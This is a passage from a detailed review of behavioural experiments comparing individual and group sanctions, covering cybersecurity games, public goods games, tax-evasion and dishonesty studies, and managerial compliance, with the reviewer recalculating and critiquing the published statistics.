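A player who obeys the norm loses one round to the repair. A player penalized for a violation loses two rounds, but the manager also restores their immunity, so they don't have to use another round for the repair. Leaving aside further attacks, a player who cares only about their own score should therefore skip the repair under individual sanctions unless the chance of a penalty is above one half.

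The risk of further attacks is another reason to comply. If an attack comes with probability 0.35 each round, the chance that it hits a particular colour is about 14 per cent. A player who delays a repair runs that risk in every round of delay, whichever sanction the manager uses. Some players would probably make repairs even without a manager.

Group sanctions weaken the manager's part of this incentive because a player who complies may be penalised anyway. Players missed 38 per cent of deadlines in the individual-sanction games. Suppose each player misses deadlines at that rate, independently of the others, and a single late player triggers the same penalty for everybody. A group sanction then has 62 per cent of the deterrent value of an individual sanction in a pair, and 15 per cent in a group of five. If the penalty instead grows with the number of unfinished tasks in the whole group,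 the deterrent value does not fall. The published rules are consistent with both versions.

### Similar compliance, lower output

The main results in *Norms and Sanctions as a Basis for Promoting Cybersecurity Practices* are:

| Measure | Individual sanctions | Group sanctions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tasks finished on time | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| Manager sanctions per 100 attacks | 23 | 47 | 0.01 |
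| Gain in security tasks from first game to second | 13.2% | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| Average score | 373 | 334 | 0.01 |
| Skipped rounds, relative to individual sanctions | 1 | 2 | below 0.01 |
| Rounds taken to restore an immunity | slightly fewer | slightly more | 0.11 |
| Peer sanctions, total | 7 | 14 | none given |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the type of sanction had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

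The most direct measure of compliance is the share of security tasks that players finished on time. The difference of five percentage points between individual and group sanctions on this measure could easily be chance. Ajmeri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that individual sanctions enforce compliance better, based on the number of manager sanctions and the gain with experience.

### What a count of group sanctions measures

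Players in a group receive a sanction whenever any one of them is late, so the number of sanctions per attack can double even if everybody behaves as before.

If each player earns 23 sanctions per 100 attacks through their own lapses, as in the individual-sanction games, and lapses are independent, at least one player in a pair will earn a sanction in about 41 of every 100 attacks. The figure is 54 for groups of three and 73 for groups of five. The observed figure of 47 lies between those for two and three players, so there is no sign that group sanctions made anyone less careful.

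This calculation treats the 23 individual sanctions per 100 attacks as a rate per player, and the number of skipped rounds suggests that this is right. If 23 were the total for a group of three, each member would have received only about eight. With the move to 47 group sanctions, each player would then have skipped about six times as many rounds, but the number only doubled.

The sanction count therefore reflects how many people are penalised for each lapse more than how often people lapse. An enforcer who used it to monitor compliance would conclude that behaviour had worsened when group sanctions began, even if it had not changed.

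### How much of the lost output is automatic?

Players scored 39 fewer points under group sanctions, a fall of about 10 per cent. Ajmeri and colleagues do not find this surprising, because compliant players lost rounds when other people failed to comply. A rough calculation suggests that these lost rounds can account for the entire fall.

A finished task was worth about 13 points on average, so the gap in scores corresponds to three tasks, or three rounds of work. At an attack probability of 0.35, a 40-round game has about 14 attacks. An extra 24 sanctions per 100 attacks therefore means more than three extra sanctions per player per game, each taking away at least two rounds. Players would lose between six and seven rounds of work, worth more than 80 points, or twice the gap that Ajmeri and colleagues observed. They would have spent some of those rounds on security tasks rather than on work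 that earns points, so the true loss should be smaller.

Output fell because the penalty was lost working time and, under group sanctions, the manager imposed it on more people. This explains the loss without supposing that group sanctions discouraged people or made them work less hard. A fine would move money from the players to the employer and need not reduce the work done. The 10 per cent loss should therefore not be assumed for workplaces that use fines, but it is relevant to an employer that disconnects a whole office from the network until one person installs a patch.

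The players skipped twice as many rounds under group sanctions as under individual sanctions, but they did not seem to notice the difference. After each game they rated how much the sanctions had hindered their work, and they gave both types similar ratings.

### Learning from a penalty

The best evidence that individual sanctions improve compliance is that players completed about 13 per cent more security tasks per attack in their second game with these sanctions than in their first. Players barely improved under group sanctions.

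Individual sanctions are easier to learn from than group sanctions, because a player who has to skip a round knows that they missed a deadline. If players lapsed equally often in both kinds of game, only about half of the group sanctions that hit a player followed a lapse of their own. The other half hit the player whatever they had done, and some players may have concluded from this that repairs were not worth the effort.

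Ajmeri and colleagues conjecture that experience increases the advantage of individual sanctions. If so, a longer experiment would find a gap in compliance larger than five percentage points. But with only two games of each kind, it is hard to tell a lasting trend from an unusually poor first game. The p-value of 0.03 is also weaker evidence because it comes from one of six comparisons between the two sanctions, and making more comparisons raises the likelihood of getting a low value by chance.

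### Few players policed one another

In Heckathorn's models and Chen and colleagues' model, group sanctions work in large part because members discipline one another. Players in the game could also do this, and did so 14 times under group sanctions and seven times under individual ones. Ajmeri and colleagues take this as a sign that group sanctions could lead workers to regulate themselves.

With only 21 peer sanctions, the 14 to 7 split between the two kinds of game is weak evidence of a difference. If each sanction had been equally likely to occur in either kind, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 19 per cent of the time. Players sanctioned a peer roughly once in every 200 turns, so these sanctions can have had little effect on compliance under either rule.

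The rules help to explain why. A peer sanction takes up a round for both the sender and the target, but it does not repair the target's computer. It may even make matters worse, because the target loses one of the three rounds available before the deadline. In the office example that Ajmeri and colleagues use to introduce peer sanctions, Bob frowns at Alex and asks him to install a patch. This takes Bob almost no effort, and Alex can install the patch at once. Group sanctions might work better in an office where a reminder is this easy than in a game where it takes up a turn.

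Players also have less at stake in one another's security than office workers. Bob worries that an intruder could reach his workstation through Alex's. In the game, attacks come from outside and hit everyone at the same time, and one player's failure to make a repair does not expose anyone else. Only the group sanction gives players a financial reason to care about each other's repairs.

### Risk seekers met more deadlines

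Before the game, players answered DOSPERT, a questionnaire that Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published in 2002. It measures willingness to take risks in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Ajmeri and colleagues used the financial and social scores to classify players as risk-averse or risk-seeking. They left out the scores for ethics and for health and safety, which may be at least as relevant to breaking a security rule.

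| Measure | Risk-averse players | Risk-seeking players |
|---|---|---|
| Security tasks finished on time | 50.4% | 66.5% |
| Rounds taken to restore an immunity | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Points per task | 12.1 | 13.5 |

All three differences have p-values below 0.01. One might expect slower repairs from risk seekers, since waiting is a gamble that the same colour will not be attacked again. But missing a deadline is also a gamble, and the risk-averse players did so about half the time. In theory, risk-averse agents should be more afraid of an uncertain penalty than risk seekers are.

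The two measures are hard to reconcile arithmetically. If risk-averse players made half of their repairs after the three-round deadline or not at all, their average delay would be at least 1.5 rounds, but the reported average is 0.36. The delay figures probably leave out late repairs, or else the two measures count lost immunities differently.

The delay figures are a misleading measure of resilience if they cover only repairs that players made on time. A player who fixes half of the problems immediately and ignores the rest would then look more resilient than one who fixes two-thirds of them slightly later. Counting every late repair as a delay of just three rounds raises the averages to about 1.7 rounds for risk-averse players and 1.4 for risk seekers, which reverses the order. Risk seekers may therefore have had the better-protected computers.

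Ajmeri and colleagues also describe risk seekers as completing their security tasks near the deadline. That description does not fit an average delay of little more than half a round, because the deadline is three rounds away.

### Claims about resilience and risk that the results do not support

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, individual sanctions offer "significantly lower resilience" than group sanctions, especially in organisations of risk seekers. But in the paper's results, resilience was slightly higher under individual sanctions, and the difference was not significant. Goyal and colleagues had described resilience under the two as equivalent.

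The abstract's claim seems to come from comparing players within the individual-sanction games, where risk seekers restored their immunities more slowly than risk-averse players. Under group sanctions, the two types did not differ significantly. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore suggest that group sanctions could work better in an organisation where most workers are risk seekers.

That suggestion requires a different comparison, because an employer with many risk seekers needs to know whether they respond faster under group sanctions than under individual ones. The gap between risk seekers and risk-averse players could also disappear because the risk-averse players slow down, which would be no reason to prefer group sanctions. A significant gap in one kind of game and a non-significant gap in the other do not prove that the gaps differ, particularly with so few players. Showing that would require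 a test of the difference between the two gaps.

The paper also concludes that sanctions which led to lost work were more effective for risk-averse workers. Yet the risk-averse players missed more deadlines and received more sanctions. Measuring the effect on either type would require comparing games with and without sanctions, but all four games had a manager who imposed them. Sanctions may have raised the risk-averse players' compliance from 20 to 50 per cent and left the risk seekers' unchanged at 66, or they may have raised only the risk seekers' compliance.

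The missing comparison also means that the main results can rank the two sanctions but cannot show how much either one increased compliance. The only evidence of that comes from the players' own reports, in which 77 per cent said that sanctions had strongly influenced their decisions.

### How much can thirty players show?

Thirty people playing four games each would produce at most 120 results. The 107 games must therefore be individual players' results, because 107 separate games with at least two players each would produce at least 214. If the groups stayed together for their hour of play, there were between six and fifteen groups.

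The small number of groups matters because results from members of the same group are not independent. When the manager penalises a group of five, that one event makes all five skip rounds and lowers their scores. A statistical test that treats the five results as independent will make the findings look more certain than they are. This problem is worst for scores and skipped rounds under group sanctions, although the large difference in skipped rounds is hardly in doubt because it follows directly from the rules.

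The same people played under both sanctions, so Ajmeri and colleagues could compare each player with themselves, and a few unusually careful people could not bias the result towards one sanction. But habits from one game may carry over into the next. A player who has just learned to make prompt repairs under individual sanctions may keep doing so under group sanctions, which would hide part of any difference.

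Comparisons between risk-averse and risk-seeking players lack this strength because they involve different people. Averages in the two tables suggest that about 13 of the 30 players counted as risk-averse. The only test the paper describes is a paired t-test, which suits two measurements of the same person, but there are no obvious pairs here. The low p-values for risk attitude are therefore less reliable than those for the type of sanction.

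Group size could also affect the results. In a group of two, a player penalised for someone else's lapse knows who was responsible and has only one person to persuade. A group of five has more potential offenders, and the penalty deters much less if a single late player triggers it in full. The results combine groups of all sizes, and six to fifteen groups are too few to analyse each size separately.

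### Why the simulations and the game disagree

The findings on compliance disagree less than the conclusions suggest. Du and colleagues found more compliance under group sanctions than under individual ones. In the game, there was no clear difference in the share of deadlines met, and the larger number of group sanctions is about what would be expected if players behaved the same way under both kinds of sanction. The game contradicts the idea that group sanctions have a large advantage, but a modest benefit could have gone undetected among thirty players.

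The two kinds of study measured different costs. In ENGMAS, group sanctions had a lower cost of sanctioning than individual ones. In the game, the manager is software that sanctions at no cost, and the cost measured is the work that players lose. Both results may be right, because group sanctions can be a small burden for the person who imposes them and a large one for everybody else.

People may also react to undeserved penalties differently from simulated workers. In the model of software developers, an innocent agent learns as much from a penalty as a guilty one, whereas the human players improved only when penalties followed their own lapses. If this difference is real, it would be enough to turn an advantage for group sanctions into a disadvantage. A designer could check for it by letting simulated agents identify whose violation caused a penalty.

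The game also leaves out the situation that most favours group sanctions, in which the enforcer detects a violation but cannot identify the violator. The game's manager overlooks some missed deadlines, but whenever it detects one, it knows who is responsible and could penalise that person alone. The software simulation comes closer to the omitted situation, because the manager who uses group sanctions judges only the finished product. The game tests whether an employer who knows the culprit should still penalise the whole office, which few of the arguments for group sanctions support.

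Finally, the human players could not leave. Simulated students who kept breaking the rules eventually dropped out, and so did simulated developers after too many failures. A player who ignored every security task stayed in the group for all 40 rounds and could keep bringing penalties on the others. In a real office, the employer might dismiss that person, or colleagues who were repeatedly punished for the lapses might resign.

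Ajmeri and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment, by Daniel Villatoro and colleagues, as evidence that group sanctions are powerful, but in that experiment a whole group punished one person. For their own game, they propose a version in which the manager's monitoring gradually declines and players rely more on peer sanctions. This would bring the game closer to the simulations, which varied what the sanctioner could observe. To be a fair test, it would need cheaper peer sanctions and some games with no manager.

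## Public goods experiments with individual and collective fines

Chapkovski compared individual and collective sanctions in a public goods game where players were fined money instead of working time. The 108 players were second- and third-year students at Columbia University. They played for 15 periods in fixed, anonymous groups of three.

### A fine too small to make compliance pay

Each period had two or three steps:

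1. Each member received 20 tokens, worth five cents each, and chose how many to put into a shared fund. Every token in the fund paid half a token to each of the three members.
2. With probability one-third, a computer checked the whole group. A member who had contributed 10 tokens or fewer counted as a violator. Under the individual rule, each violator lost 7 tokens. Under the collective rule, all three members lost 7 tokens if at least one of them was a violator.
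3. In two of the four treatments, members could then deduct up to 10 points from each colleague. A point cost the sender 1 token and the target 2.

The steps follow Chen and colleagues' model, but members could contribute any amount and punish anyone, including those who had complied. Chapkovski drew the checks in advance so that groups in every treatment had similar histories of checks. His instructions avoided loaded words such as "punishment" and "authority".

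A member who contributes the required 11 tokens gets 5.5 of them back, so complying costs 5.5 tokens. A violator's expected fine is a third of 7, or 2.33 tokens. Someone who cares only about money will therefore violate under either rule. The individual fine would have to exceed 16.5 tokens to change that.

Members have even less reason to comply under the collective fine. In the treatment with peer sanctions, 36 per cent of contributions under the collective rule were violations. If violations are independent, both of a member's colleagues comply 41 per cent of the time, and the deterrent value falls to about 0.96 tokens. At this violation rate, the collective fine would have to exceed 40 tokens, twice what a member receives in a period, for compliance to be profitable.

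Peer sanctions were a far stronger threat. A colleague who assigned three points took away 6 tokens, more than it cost to comply, and two colleagues together could take away 40.

### Contributions under the two rules

| | Individual fine | Collective fine |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, no peer sanctions | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Average contribution, with peer sanctions | 11.35 | 10.03 |
| Violations, no peer sanctions | 47% | 51% |
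| Violations, with peer sanctions | 31% | 36% |

Without peer sanctions, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Average contributions began at 10 to 12 tokens under both rules, started to fall after the fifth or sixth period, and reached 5 or 6 tokens by the end. With peer sanctions, contributions stayed at about half the endowment until they dropped in the last period.

Chapkovski predicted that, when peer sanctions were available, collective fines would raise contributions by leading members to police one another more. Instead, contributions were 1.32 tokens lower than under the individual rule. The fine may have added too little to members' existing incentive to police one another. When a member gives nothing instead of 11 tokens, each of the others receives 5.5 tokens less from the fund. The collective fine increases that loss by at most 2.33 tokens, and by nothing if the third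 member is also violating.

As in the office game, every treatment included a penalty, so the results cannot show how much either fine increased compliance. The threshold seems to have mattered, since 28 per cent of all contributions were exactly 11 tokens. Players in public goods games often give exactly half of their money, but half would have been 10 tokens, which counted as a violation. Another 31 per cent were zero and 22 per cent were the full 20.

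### How reliable is the difference?

The gap of 1.32 tokens has a p-value just below 0.01. However, the test treats the 855 contributions in the two treatments with peer sanctions as independent, although they came from only 57 people in 19 groups. By a rough calculation from Chapkovski's published figures, allowing for repeated choices by the same person raises the standard error of the gap from about 0.5 tokens to about 1.8. With a standard error that large, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

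Chapkovski's own regression supports the same conclusion. Without interactions between the rule and other characteristics, the estimated effect of the collective rule is −0.70 tokens (standard error 1.17), which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 tokens to a gain of about 1.6. This estimate combines the treatments with and without peer sanctions, so it does not directly test whether the collective rule does worse when peers can punish. It also ignores the influence that members of the same group have on one another, and the whole experiment had only 36 groups.

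The published table of participants also contains a slip. It lists 24 people in the collective treatment without peer sanctions, but 405 observations over 15 periods imply 27. With 27, the four treatments add up to the stated total of 108.

The abstract's statement that collective sanctions are ineffective is thus too strong if it means that they cannot work. The experiment gives no evidence that a weak collective fine does better than a weak individual one, and only slight evidence that it does worse.

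### Opposite results for men and women

With peer sanctions available, women contributed 12.0 tokens on average under the individual rule and 8.1 under the collective rule. Men contributed more under the collective rule, averaging 14.7 tokens compared with 10.0 under the individual rule. From the individual to the collective rule, the share of violations rose from 34 to 43 per cent among women and fell from 24 to 18 per cent among men. Without peer sanctions, neither sex responded much to the choice of rule.

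These seemingly large differences are based on very few men. The averages for men, women and everyone together imply that there were about ten men in the individual treatment and eight in the collective one. If one of those eight had given 10 tokens every period instead of 20, the men's average there would have been 1.25 tokens lower. Chapkovski did not set out to study gender, and he cites two large reviews that found no substantial difference between men and women in cooperation generally.

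In Chapkovski's other regressions, once the effect of the rule can differ between men and women, the coefficient for collective sanctions is about −2.5 tokens. He describes this as the effect of collective sanctions in themselves, but it is the effect on women. The effect on men is about +2.5 tokens.

### After a check or a fine

According to Chapkovski, people who paid a fine under the individual rule contributed less in the next period, while those who paid one under the collective rule contributed more, at least briefly. In the office game, by contrast, players improved as they experienced individual sanctions but hardly improved under group sanctions.

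One possible reason for the drop after an individual fine is the gambler's fallacy. A player who has just been checked may think another check is unlikely, although the probability is still one-third.

Everyone who paid an individual fine had violated the norm, but under the collective rule with peer sanctions, assuming violations were independent, about half of those who paid had complied. A rise in contributions after a collective fine may therefore come partly from people who were already contributing, and does not prove that the fine reformed violators.

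Checks that ended without a fine had a clearer effect. In the regression for all treatments, a check raised contributions in the next period by about 1.2 tokens, while a fine after the check lowered them by about 1.3. The increase after a check without a fine was barely visible under the individual rule. Under the collective rule, members learn from such a check that both of their colleagues complied, which may encourage them to keep contributing.

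### Unfairness and penalties for people who complied

After the game, players rated on a four-point scale how fair the rule they had played under was. Chapkovski then described the other rule and asked them to compare the two. More than half considered the collective rule unfair. Women judged it more harshly than men, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Players who thought their rule fairer also contributed more, and Chapkovski sees unfairness as a key reason why collective sanctions failed. But players rated the fairness of their rule after 15 periods of play. Someone who had repeatedly paid for a colleague's violations would probably contribute less and call the rule unfair, even if the lost money was the real reason for contributing less.

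There is better evidence that penalties for cooperators reduce cooperation. Chapkovski cites experiments that found this when group members punished cooperators deliberately and when they did so by mistake because their information was unreliable. Punishing people who contribute more than oneself is called antisocial punishment. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, studied it among students in Valencia, who played 20 rounds without peer sanctions and then 20 with them. In an ordinary public goods game, antisocial punishment was common and peer sanctions did little good.

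Fatas and Mateu also ran a version in which the fund paid out according to the lowest contribution in the group, so a low contributor could not profit from others' higher contributions. Antisocial punishment was rare, low contributors did not retaliate, and peer sanctions raised contributions substantially.

A collective fine triggered by a single violation has a similar structure, because one low contributor spoils the result for everybody. If the fine were large, members might therefore accept discipline from their colleagues more readily. In Chapkovski's game, the fine was small compared with what a violator gained from the ordinary fund, so free riding was still profitable.

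### A punisher within the group

The earlier paper closest to Chapkovski's is *On the (In)effectiveness of Collective Punishment*, an unpublished 2007 paper by the political scientist Eric Dickson. One randomly chosen member of each five-person group acted as an authority and could punish the others collectively. In some groups the authority earned more when the others contributed more, and in others its interests were opposed to theirs. Chapkovski reports that collective punishment had a small, short-lived positive effect when interests were aligned and a purely negative effect when they were opposed.

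Dickson's authority always detected low contributions and decided for itself whether to punish them, whereas Chapkovski's computer checked a third of the time and followed a fixed rule. A computer has nothing to gain from a fine, but members who face a human authority may ask why it is punishing them, and they have a reason to resist if its interests are opposed to theirs.

Dickson's results cannot show whether it is better to penalise one person or everyone. Dominik Duell, Friederike Mengel and colleagues point out in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* that he had no comparison group without collective punishment. Members of his groups could also punish one another privately, but this cost more than in most experiments, and the penalties were too small to stop free riding.

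### Random exclusion from the fund

In *Blind justice*, Fatas, Morales and Ubeda (2010) found that a penalty unrelated to individual guilt increased cooperation. Players contributed to a team account and could not see each other's contributions. The experimenters measured the group's performance as R, a number from 0 to 1. Each member then received a share of the profit with probability R and nothing otherwise. If R was 0.7, every member had a 30 per cent chance of receiving nothing, whatever they had contributed.

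Suppose that the account under this scheme works like Chapkovski's fund and pays each member half a token for every token contributed. Each extra token then increases both the contributor's share and the chance of receiving it. Together, these effects return an average of R tokens to the contributor, compared with half a token if there is no risk of exclusion. At a performance of R = 0.8, contributing one token therefore costs an average of 0.2 tokens instead of 0.5.

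Under Chapkovski's collective fine, a member's contribution affects the penalty only if it crosses the 11-token threshold and both colleagues also comply. Chapkovski argues that random exclusion succeeded because of its design, in which the probability of exclusion rose with the number of violators. This difference could explain why random exclusion raised cooperation and the collective fine did not.

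That is too strong if the returns were similar to his. In the calculation above, an extra token returns less than it costs until everyone contributes everything, so a self-interested member would still keep it. When performance is below 0.5, the risk of exclusion even weakens the incentive to contribute, because a member is unlikely to receive a share. Fatas and colleagues did not observe convergence to full contribution. They attribute the increase in cooperation to "hot", or emotional, reactions to punishment.

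Chapkovski reports that players considered random exclusion procedurally unfair but cooperated more anyway. A penalty can therefore increase cooperation even when people consider it unfair, which counts against unfairness as the main explanation for his own result.

Attitudes to risk may also matter, because a member facing random exclusion loses either everything from the account or nothing. Duell and colleagues note that risk aversion may strengthen the effect of penalties that fall on randomly chosen members. If so, risk-averse agents should respond more to random exclusion than to a certain loss of the same average size, and risk-seeking agents should respond less.

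### Groups that choose their own penalty

Duell and colleagues compared penalties for individuals with penalties for whole groups when information about individuals was poor. Players formed groups of four for 50 rounds. In each round, each player received 20 tokens, which they could either contribute in full or keep, and another 10 that they could not contribute. Everyone learned the group's exact total. Each player also received a signal about whether each other member had contributed, but the signal was wrong 40 per cent of the time.

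The experimenters varied who was penalized and when players decided on the penalty. In the individual treatments, a member could take 15 tokens from a colleague at a cost of 5. In the collective treatments, each member stated whether everyone should lose 20 tokens, and the computer carried out one randomly drawn member's choice. In half of these treatments, players decided after seeing the contributions, and in the other half they committed beforehand and the penalty followed automatically. A collective penalty that had been committed to beforehand applied whenever anyone failed to contribute.

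The share of players who contributed in the last ten rounds was:

| Target of the penalty | Decided afterwards | Committed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 29% | 50% |
| Whole group | 30% | 66% |

Without punishment, the share was 34 per cent. When players decided on punishment afterwards, it made no difference whether the penalty fell on one person or on everybody. When they committed beforehand, the share was 17 percentage points higher with the collective penalty than with the individual one, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.09). The comparison covers 49 of the 71 groups that played these four treatments. When all 23 groups that could commit to the collective penalty are included, the share for that treatment is 62 per cent.

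Noisy signals put individual punishment at a disadvantage. A member who holds back looks guilty to a given colleague 60 per cent of the time, and a contributor looks guilty 40 per cent of the time. If the colleague has committed to punishing anyone who looks guilty, holding back raises the expected penalty by 20 per cent of 15 tokens, or 3 tokens. With three such colleagues, the increase is 9 tokens. Contributing costs 10 tokens, so holding back still earns more on average, even with full commitment to individual punishment.

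The collective penalty depends only on the group's total contribution, which everyone knows. If the other three members contribute, holding back saves a member 10 tokens but costs 20. If somebody else has already held back, a member has no reason to contribute.

Duell and colleagues chose the noise level to study situations in which individual punishment fails. In versions of the game with more accurate signals, peer punishment solved the free-rider problem. Their result therefore agrees with the threshold from the first section, which gives group fines the advantage only if the enforcer is bad at identifying violators.

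Groups that actually adopted the collective penalty contributed 81 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent in rounds where they did not. Cooperative groups were more likely to vote for it, which explains part of this gap. But a random draw decided whose vote counted, so Duell and colleagues could compare groups with the same number of votes in favour:

| Votes in favour, out of four | Contributed, penalty adopted | Contributed, penalty not adopted |
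|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | 44% |
| Two | 76% | 43% |
| Three | 92% | 56% |

The difference is significant for two and three votes but not for one. This is good evidence that a collective penalty can work when at least half of the group wants it.

Knowing about the penalty in advance cannot be the whole explanation, because Chapkovski's players also knew the rule beforehand and the computer applied it automatically. However, his players had no vote, and their expected fine was less than half of what a violator saved. In the game with a vote, the penalty was certain and twice what a violator saved if everyone else contributed. An experiment that imposed this penalty without a vote would show how much the vote itself mattered.

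### Lying about taxes

Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues make the most direct recent comparison of punishing individuals and punishing groups in *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty* (2026). They recruited 702 people in the UK for an online game about tax evasion. Each group of three represented the accounting department of an invented company. In each of five rounds, every member reported an income, which was taxed at 25 per cent. The true income was always 1,000 points. Reporting less saved tax and could earn the member a larger bonus.

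Some groups faced no audits, while others faced a 30 per cent chance of one. The penalty depended either on each member's own report or on the group's average report. The experimenters also varied whether members earned money from their own report or from the group's average.

In the plan Zickfeld and colleagues preregistered, an honest report earned a bonus of £0.50. A report of zero earned £2, or nothing if an audit caught it. When members kept their own earnings and were punished only for their own lies, a complete lie therefore earned £1.40 on average, nearly three times as much as honesty. Group punishment made honesty even less attractive, since an honest member could lose the £0.50 because of a colleague's lie, so they predicted that individual punishment would deter lying more effectively.

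They found the opposite. Audits raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points overall, and group punishment raised it by 5.6 points more than individual punishment did. This advantage was about the same whether members earned money separately or together. The advantage is small, but it comes from a much larger sample than Chapkovski's.

Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group*, a summary of the experiment, suggests that social responsibility and concern for others may explain the result. This explanation would fit the difference between the two games. When players in the tax game earned money separately, a lie could hurt a colleague only through the group penalty. In Chapkovski's game, a player who contributed nothing already hurt the others through the fund, so the collective fine gave a considerate player little extra reason to comply.

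The timing of feedback may matter just as much. Players in the tax game learned about audits and their colleagues' reports only after all five rounds, so paying for someone else's lie could not discourage them while they were still making decisions. The experiment therefore measured the effect of threatening group punishment, but not of experiencing it. Chapkovski's players faced both for 15 periods, which is closer to a workplace that fines a team every month.

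### When nobody can identify the liar

Other recent experiments study collective penalties where individual ones are impossible. In the Mind Game, players think of a number, see a random number on a screen and earn money if they report a match. Nobody can tell whether a particular player lied, but an unusually high share of reported matches shows that some did. *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* (Schild, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments in which collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40 per cent compared with control conditions.

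Schild considers this reduction similar to those in studies of individual punishment, but comparisons across experiments are rough. The collective penalty did well compared with no penalty, which is the practical alternative in this setting.

The experiments also tested for personality differences. People with low scores for honesty and humility lied more, but the collective penalty reduced their lying too. In an exploratory analysis, people high in emotionality responded more strongly to the penalty than others did. Schild suggests that they may be more sensitive to harm to others or worry more about bad outcomes. The second explanation would be relevant to risk attitudes, but the result does not distinguish between the two.

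People may lie less for reasons other than fear of a penalty. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment* (2026), Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues had 1,556 people play the Mind Game under one of three conditions. Some faced no punishment. Others faced a collective loss if dishonesty in the group exceeded a threshold, but the loss was too small to outweigh an individual's gain from lying. The rest were told that dishonesty should not exceed the same threshold, but faced no penalty if it did.

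The collective penalty reduced lying, but the message without a penalty reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a penalty can encourage people to calculate what a lie is worth, which weakens the effect of telling them that lying is wrong. Their result suggests that in some experiments without a message-only condition, an effect attributed to the penalty is due to the norm. This problem does not affect Chapkovski's comparison of the two fines, because players under both rules learned of the same 11-token threshold.

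Threats can also backfire. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* (2022), experimenters told 49 students that there had been cheating in the first round of a dice game and that the whole group would suffer if it continued. Dishonesty rose in the second round. Zickfeld and colleagues give this result little weight because the sample was small and there was no control group. Honest students also learned from the announcement that others had cheated, which may itself have encouraged them to cheat.

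### What the penalties cost in earnings

Chapkovski's players earned an average of $22.40 under individual fines and $21.70 under collective ones, including $5 for taking part. The 70-cent difference was not statistically significant, but it is about what the rules alone would produce. If violations were independent, the collective rule would have taken about one more token from each person per period, or 73 cents over the game.

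Peer sanctions raised contributions by two to three tokens but did not raise average earnings, which were $21.90 with sanctions and $22.20 without. The larger fund should have added nearly a dollar per person, so members must have lost more than a dollar each by deducting points from one another.

The losses from penalties differed more in the game with noisy signals. Over all 50 rounds, individual punishment destroyed 13 per cent of players' earnings before penalties without commitment and 17 per cent with commitment. The collective penalties destroyed only 8 and 7 per cent. Commitment to individual punishment raised contributions but did not significantly raise earnings, because the false signals led members to penalise many contributors.

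Even the committed collective penalty raised earnings only late in the game. Players in that treatment earned about 39 tokens per round over the whole game, compared with 40 for players who had no means of punishment. In the last ten rounds they earned more, 40 tokens compared with 37. A collective penalty is most wasteful in groups that keep triggering it. In groups where only one member had voted for the penalty, average earnings were 34 tokens when the draw imposed it and 38 when it did not, although this difference could be due to chance.

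In a dice game studied by Jiang and Villeval (2024), too much lying exposed the whole group to a sanction. The vast majority of players earned less than they would have with honest reporting, and in most groups this persisted over time. Groups of three triggered the risk of a sanction less often than groups of six.

The effect of punishment on earnings depends heavily on the details of the game. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 7,100 people that varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions. The effect of allowing punishment ranged from a 43 per cent improvement in welfare to a 44 per cent reduction. Chapkovski's four treatments all used the same group size, fine and probability of a check, so changing any of these could have changed which rule performed best.

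## Managers whose violations can cost a co-worker money

When every member of a group can break a rule, those who comply may do so because they care about their colleagues, fear their colleagues' reactions, or are guessing what their colleagues will do. Huo and Sooy, in *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, isolated concern for colleagues with an experiment in which only one person in each group could break the rule. A second person, who had no say in the decision and nothing to gain from a violation, could also be penalized.

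The 369 participants came from a Canadian business school's pool of volunteers and were 19.5 years old on average. They played in groups of three, made up of a manager, a co-worker and an investor. The manager and co-worker first named their firm and worked together to identify advertising slogans, an exercise meant to make them feel like colleagues. Each then had a salary of 75,000 units of an experimental currency, with 15,000 units worth one Canadian dollar.

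The firm also had a profit of 75,000, and a regulation required the manager to pay all of it to the investor. The manager could pay out 100, 80 or 0 per cent. The manager kept three-quarters of any money held back and lost the other quarter, which represented the cost of hiding it.

Regulators could fine only payouts below 80 per cent. Huo and Sooy therefore call a payout of 80 per cent minimal compliance, which satisfies the letter of the law, and a payout of 100 per cent full compliance, which satisfies its spirit. A manager who paid out nothing had a 50 per cent chance of being audited and fined 30,000 or 75,000. In some groups only the manager paid the fine, while in others the co-worker also paid the same amount.

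| Manager's choice | Manager receives | Co-worker receives | Investor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out 100% | 75,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Pay out 80% | 86,250 | 75,000 | 60,000 |
| Pay out nothing, no audit | 131,250 | 75,000 | 0 |
| Pay out nothing, audit, fine of 30,000 | 101,250 | 75,000, or 45,000 if both pay | 0 |
| Pay out nothing, audit, fine of 75,000 | 56,250 | 75,000, or 0 if both pay | 0 |

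### Violating pays, whoever bears the fine

A manager who keeps the whole profit gains 56,250. The expected fine is 15,000 or 37,500, half of the full fine of 30,000 or 75,000, which leaves an average gain of 41,250 or 18,750. Minimal compliance brings in 11,250, and full compliance brings in nothing. A risk-neutral manager who cares only about money will therefore violate under either fine.

Penalising the co-worker as well does not change this calculation. Unlike group members in the earlier studies, the co-worker cannot trigger the fine, so the deterrent value for the manager is 15,000 or 37,500 under both rules. Any difference in managers' behaviour between the two rules must come from something other than their own expected penalty.

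A manager who does care about the co-worker should respond mainly to the larger fine. When the fine is 30,000, moving from violation to minimal compliance costs a risk-neutral manager 30,000 on average and saves the co-worker 15,000, so the manager would have to care about the co-worker's loss twice as much as their own. With the larger fine, the same move costs the manager 7,500 and saves the co-worker 37,500, so caring a fifth as much is enough.

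### More minimal compliance, less full compliance

The 123 managers made these choices:

| Choice | Only the manager pays (68 managers) | Both pay (55 managers) |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 16 (23.5%) | 5 (9.1%) |
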